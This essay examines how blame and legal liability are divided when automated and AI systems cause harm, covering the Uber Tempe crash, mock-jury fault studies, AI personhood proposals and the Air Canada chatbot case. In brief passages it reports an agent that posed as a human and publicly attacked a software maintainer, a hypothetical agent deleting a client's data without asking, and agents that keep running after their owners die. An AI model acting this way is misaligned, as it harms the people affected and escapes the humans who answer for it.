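In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor's office did not explain the decision further. Meyer (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

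Herzberg's family could learn much from the NTSB about why Uber's car did not brake. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. A criminal court could have judged Uber's reasons, but the prosecutor decided not to charge the company.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, discusses the Tempe crash as an example of a wider pattern in which a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

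Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The term "human error" usually refers to mistakes by operators, not by the people who designed the control room.

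Automation can also make operators worse at the job it leaves them. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness tends to fall as automation increases, and that skills fade when people stop using them. A pilot or safety driver may have nothing to do for hours and then have to take over within seconds, in a situation the machine could not handle.

Not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Within days of the Tempe crash, by contrast, television stations were showing video of Vasquez looking down.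 The NTSB's full account of Uber's decisions came 20 months later.

Vasquez fits the concept only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on misleading information, whereas she could have seen Herzberg by looking through the windscreen. She would have deserved some blame even if Uber had managed its tests perfectly. But Uber would also have deserved blame if she had looked up in time, because its decisions would have been just as risky. Schieman made the same point about the officers who left Steven Green on duty. Her fault therefore does not reduce Uber's. The problem with the outcome is that she was the only one who had to answer for the crash in a criminal court, not that she had to answer for it at all.

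### Dividing the fault without the machine

Moral blame need not add up to a fixed total, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same death. In compensation cases, however, an American jury may have to divide the fault for an injury among the parties who contributed to it, in percentages that add up to 100. A judge uses these to work out who pays. An AI system cannot be one of the parties, because it is not a legal person. If jurors think it was partly at fault, they have to assign its share to someone else.

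Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four stories about unintended harm involving generative AI. The stories were about a fake kidnapping made convincing by a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

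Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants gave it some fault in 97 of the 389 individual judgements that passed the check (25%). They blamed it most often for the leaked manuscript (40%) and the deleted data (37%), the two stories in which the researchers had given the company a part in causing the harm. They blamed it for the weight-loss plan in 10% of judgements.

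Some participants blamed the AI itself. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data without asking, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% but added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

#### Why the estimates range from 27% to 73%

Three participants initially divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, assigning 15% to the AI. When the AI was removed from the division, each participant handled that 15% differently.

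| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the responsibility to the company. Participant B wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility" and raised everyone's share in proportion. Participant C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's.

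The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user. Whether Participant B's answer counts depends on what the company should have received. If the company should take over everything its AI did, the leakage is

(rise in the victim's share) + (rise in the user's share),

which is 0 points for A, 8 for B and 25 for C. But B may not have meant to shift anything. With the AI gone, the remaining shares still had to add up to 100, so B may simply have scaled them up:

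expected share = first share × 100 / (100 − AI's share).

For the victim, that is 10 × 100/85, or about 12%. By this standard, B's answer has no leakage and C's has about 17 points. The table shows the results for everyone who had blamed the AI, ignoring very small changes.

| Who received more than expected | If the company should take the AI's whole share | If everyone's share should grow in proportion |
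|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 of 97 (73%) | 26 of 95 (27%) |

(The totals differ because two judgements had put all the fault on the AI, which left no other shares to scale up.)

Both percentages therefore describe the same answers, and neither covers everyone in the experiment. Leakage occurred in about 18% of all 389 judgements by the first measure and 7% by the second. The victim's share grew in 40 of the 97 judgements, but it grew more than proportional scaling would explain in only 13 of the 95.

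Legal arguments support each standard. An employer is normally liable for the whole of an employee's fault. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for both shares, 64% in total. If an AI system is like an employee, the company should take all of the system's share. When one of several wrongdoers has gone bankrupt, courts more often divide its share among the others in proportion to their fault. But a bankrupt wrongdoer made its own decisions, and its share is divided because nobody else is specially responsible for it. A company chose to release its AI system and could have changed how it worked, so the comparison with an employee seems closer. The proportional standard is more useful for the psychological question of whether people went out of their way to blame the victim or user.

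The experiment probably can't settle that question. Every participant lost the option of blaming the AI, so no group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Some of the 27% may have had second thoughts about the victim.

#### What the shift costs a victim

Suppose a bakery hires an accountant, who uses an AI agent to tidy the bakery's files. The agent deletes its order book, and the bakery, which kept no backup, loses $100,000. A juror first puts 10% of the fault on the bakery, 30% on the accountant, 40% on the AI company and 20% on the AI. Once the AI is off the list, the juror raises the bakery's share to 20% and the accountant's to 40%, and leaves the company at 40%. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

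How much this matters depends on the legal rules, which differ between American states. The bakery may lose a great deal if each defendant pays only for its own share and the accountant has no money. Under joint and several liability, it can collect everything it is owed from any defendant who was at fault. The bakery gets nothing in states that apply contributory negligence if it was itself at fault at all.

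| What the bakery can collect | If the company takes the AI's share | After the juror's change |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays its own share, and both can pay | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| Each pays its own share, but the accountant has no money | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability, and the accountant has no money | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would protect the bakery if the accountant could not pay, but not from the juror's decision to raise the bakery's own share of the fault. The proposal would not have helped in 23 of the 97 judgements that blamed the AI, because the extra fault went only to the victim.

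In a third round, the researchers explained various liability rules to participants and gave them a calculator that showed who would pay what. Few people changed their findings enough to move the case across a rule's threshold. This happened in 10 of 258 judgements under rules with such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without one. The result is some evidence against the possible objection that jurors would invent faults in a rich company to make sure the victim was paid.

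Participants who did cross a threshold never mentioned the money. One cut a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the victim's compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised a company's share from 10% to 51% because they assumed it had promised to keep the data safe, though there was no such promise in the story.

### Does blaming a machine let people off?

Other experiments suggest that it depends on which people are being judged. Meier and colleagues, who found that blame followed the broken norm, also found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether the parties were humans or machines. A driver who streams television at the wheel breaks a norm that everyone knows, while a decision to halve the number of operators per car looks like ordinary management. That may be part of why Vasquez got so much of the blame in Tempe.

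In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo examined how people assign responsibility when a machine seems human. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated how much of a mind the AI seemed to have on a seven-point scale. For each extra point, they gave the AI about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

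This was only a correlation, and because the total was fixed, extra blame for the AI had to come from the other parties' shares. Joo therefore ran further experiments that varied how human the AI seemed. In one version, an AI that decided who got a vaccine was described as a tall 30-year-old called Tay who liked hiking and had a dog. Seeing more mind in the AI led people to blame it more, but when they rated each party separately, they did not blame the company less, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*. The trade-off evidently arises only when people have to divide a fixed amount of blame. Juries often do, so a company might benefit if a court ever let them assign a share to a friendly, human-sounding AI.

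By contrast, the mock jurors who saw more mind in AI systems gave the AI hardly any more fault, and the small association could be due to chance. But the researchers had asked about the AI systems the jurors used in daily life, not the one in the story. Someone who sees no mind in their own chatbot might still see some in an agent that deletes files on its own initiative.

Working alongside a machine can also make a person seem *more* responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave participants stories about bank teams that had processed loans badly, for example by discriminating against applicants. The stories didn't show which team member had made the mistake. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, participants rated a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the employee's teammate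 was an AI rather than another human. They did so even when they imagined being the employee themselves. In the first study, they assigned themselves 48 points when working with an AI and 41 when working with a person.

This is surprising, because people usually try to avoid blame, and Joo cites an earlier study in which participants blamed a machine partner for bad outcomes and credited themselves for good ones. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less free to act on its own, which they think made the human seem to have the real discretion. How much mind people saw in the AI did not explain the effect. The researchers had not registered the studies in advance, so the result needs repeating, but if it holds, it would help explain how moral crumple zones arise. If people assume that the human could have overruled the machine, they will blame her whether or not she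 could.

These findings are compatible because Joo's participants judged a company, while Nyilasy and colleagues' participants judged an employee. When a machine is involved, people might shift blame from the company that made it to the person who works beside it. Uber's safety driver was in that position, but the shift remains a guess because Joo's list of parties included no such employee.

### Electronic persons and a chatbot at an airline

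Making the machine a legal person could let it bear its own share of the blame, which might otherwise fall on the wrong people. A legal person is anything, human or not, that can hold legal rights and duties. Companies, for example, can own property, sign contracts and be sued, although few people think they have feelings.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for robots. It suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for damage they caused. It also proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which would not require robots to be persons. More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, partly because they feared it would let manufacturers escape responsibility, and the Commission did not adopt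 the idea. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues explain that a new EU directive treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defective AI products released from 9 December 2026, even if nobody proves negligence.

Air Canada has made the kind of argument that the letter's signatories feared. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund him. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its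 website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

If the tribunal had agreed with Air Canada, Moffatt would have had a claim against a program with no money. The chatbot could have apologised, but unlike Air Canada, it could not have changed the refund policy or explained why the airline had let it give advice that contradicted the policy.

Some American states have ruled out this kind of defence in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, and Utah did so in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property or running companies. These measures prevent the machine from being held liable, but they do not settle how humans should divide the machine's share of the blame. For some discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and deployers according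 to how much each was to blame.

### Arresting a machine like a ship

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that banning legal personhood for AI altogether would be a mistake. They think it is pointless to ask whether an AI is *really* a person, and instead treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. For example, an AI agent could be sued without having the right to vote and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

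Their model is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in distant countries. Courts therefore allow a claim against the ship itself. If the owner does not appear to defend it, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims.

Leibo and colleagues think AI agents will create the same problem. An agent that earned enough to rent its own servers could keep running after its owner died. Requiring every agent to have a human owner would not help once the owner was dead or untraceable. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case that has already happened. An agent built with the free program OpenClaw publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. The agent presented itself as a human, and nobody could identify the person running it.

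Under the proposal, such agents would have to register and set aside money or insurance for any harm they caused before they could do business. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner could let a slave trade with. If the business failed, the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A court could take an AI agent's money, cancel its registration or cut off its access to computers. Leibo and colleagues also cite the view that punishing a machine could satisfy people's need for justice, which would address what Danaher calls the retribution gap.

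Unlike a ship, which is valuable and hard to replace, software is easy to copy. Leibo and colleagues admit that a punished agent might start again under a new name, as dishonest businesses do when they close one company and open another. They suggest that the firms supplying the underlying AI models could refuse service to unregistered agents. But owners who want to stay hidden could avoid this by running a freely available model on their own computers.

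### An answer for victims or a shield for companies

The limit on the owner's liability is a more serious problem, because it would also apply to owners who are easy to find. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance each year of causing a loss of $400,000, and a safeguard costing $5,000 a year would cut this to 1%. An owner who has to pay for all the harm saves, on average,

(0.03 − 0.01) × $400,000 = $8,000

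a year by buying the safeguard, so it is worth the cost. If the agent's fund holds $50,000 and the owner is liable for nothing more, the saving is only

(0.03 − 0.01) × $50,000 = $1,000,

and the owner is better off without it. When the loss occurs, the victims receive an eighth of what they lost. (These figures are invented too.) A regulator could demand a larger fund, but would have to know in advance how much damage each agent might do.

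Maritime law suggests a better arrangement. A claim against the ship gives victims another way to recover their money and need not release the owner. An AI agent's fund could likewise pay first, with the owner, if found, liable for the rest. Personhood on these terms would not have helped Air Canada, but it could help someone harmed by an agent with no known owner. Compulsory insurance might achieve much the same without calling the agent a person, if someone checked that each agent was insured and shut down any whose policy lapsed.

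Neither arrangement would give victims reasons. Seizing a ship does not explain the collision, and a court's power to empty an AI agent's account would not make the agent morally answerable. The agent might be able to report what it had detected and what it did next, as the data from Uber's car showed. Herzberg's family could also ask why only one person was in the car and why nobody was checking the recordings. Those were Uber's decisions, and a law that took damages from the car instead of the company would have made it easier for Uber to avoid explaining them.
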